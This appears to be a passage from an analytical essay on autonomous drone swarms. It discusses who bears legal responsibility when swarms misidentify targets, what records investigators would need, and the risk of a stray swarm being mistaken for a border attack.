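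Suppose the operator carefully confirmed the right truck, but the drones then lost it and destroyed a school bus. Criminal courts generally convict people for what they intended or for risks they knowingly took. An operator who had no reason to expect the mistake and no means of stopping the drones probably neither intended to hit the bus nor knowingly risked doing so. Punishing that operator would be unfair and would do little to prevent similar mistakes.

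A commander who knew from tests that the drones sometimes switched to another vehicle, and still sent them to a busy road, accepted that risk. If the developer hid the test results, the commander may have a defence, and investigators would have to look at the company. The state can be responsible for violations by its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime.

The December draft would help establish such facts. It asks states to use a responsible chain of command, train operators, provide understandable displays and investigate incidents. For a swarm, investigators would also need records of which drone identified the target, what it sent to the others and when the drones changed roles. Without these records, they might be unable to tell whether the operator, the network or a corrupted message was at fault.

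### When an adversary misreads a swarm

An army could plausibly mistake a stray, unarmed swarm for an attack, as Verbruggen warned, because radar doesn't show intentions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli mention a White House lockdown caused by something that looked like a small aircraft on radar but may have been a flock of birds. They also write that swarms could be used for deception, with scattered drones coordinating their signals to look like one much larger vehicle. If an army practises this, its neighbours have a reason to distrust what they see.

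Suppose 20 unarmed drones patrolling a border lose satellite navigation and drift across it. From the ground, they look like the first wave of an attack. The neighbouring army may call the other side, but an operator who has lost contact can't turn the drones round or prove that they are harmless. If the neighbour's air defences react automatically, they may fire before the call ends, and the side that sent the drones may take this as an attack on its aircraft.

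The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution offer little help here because they govern how armies fight once an armed conflict has begun. The December draft contains no procedure for warning a neighbour about a stray swarm. States could make a separate agreement, for example to keep patrol swarms several kilometres from borders and fit them with transponders that identify them as unarmed. Neighbours would still have to believe the signal, and an attacker could copy it.
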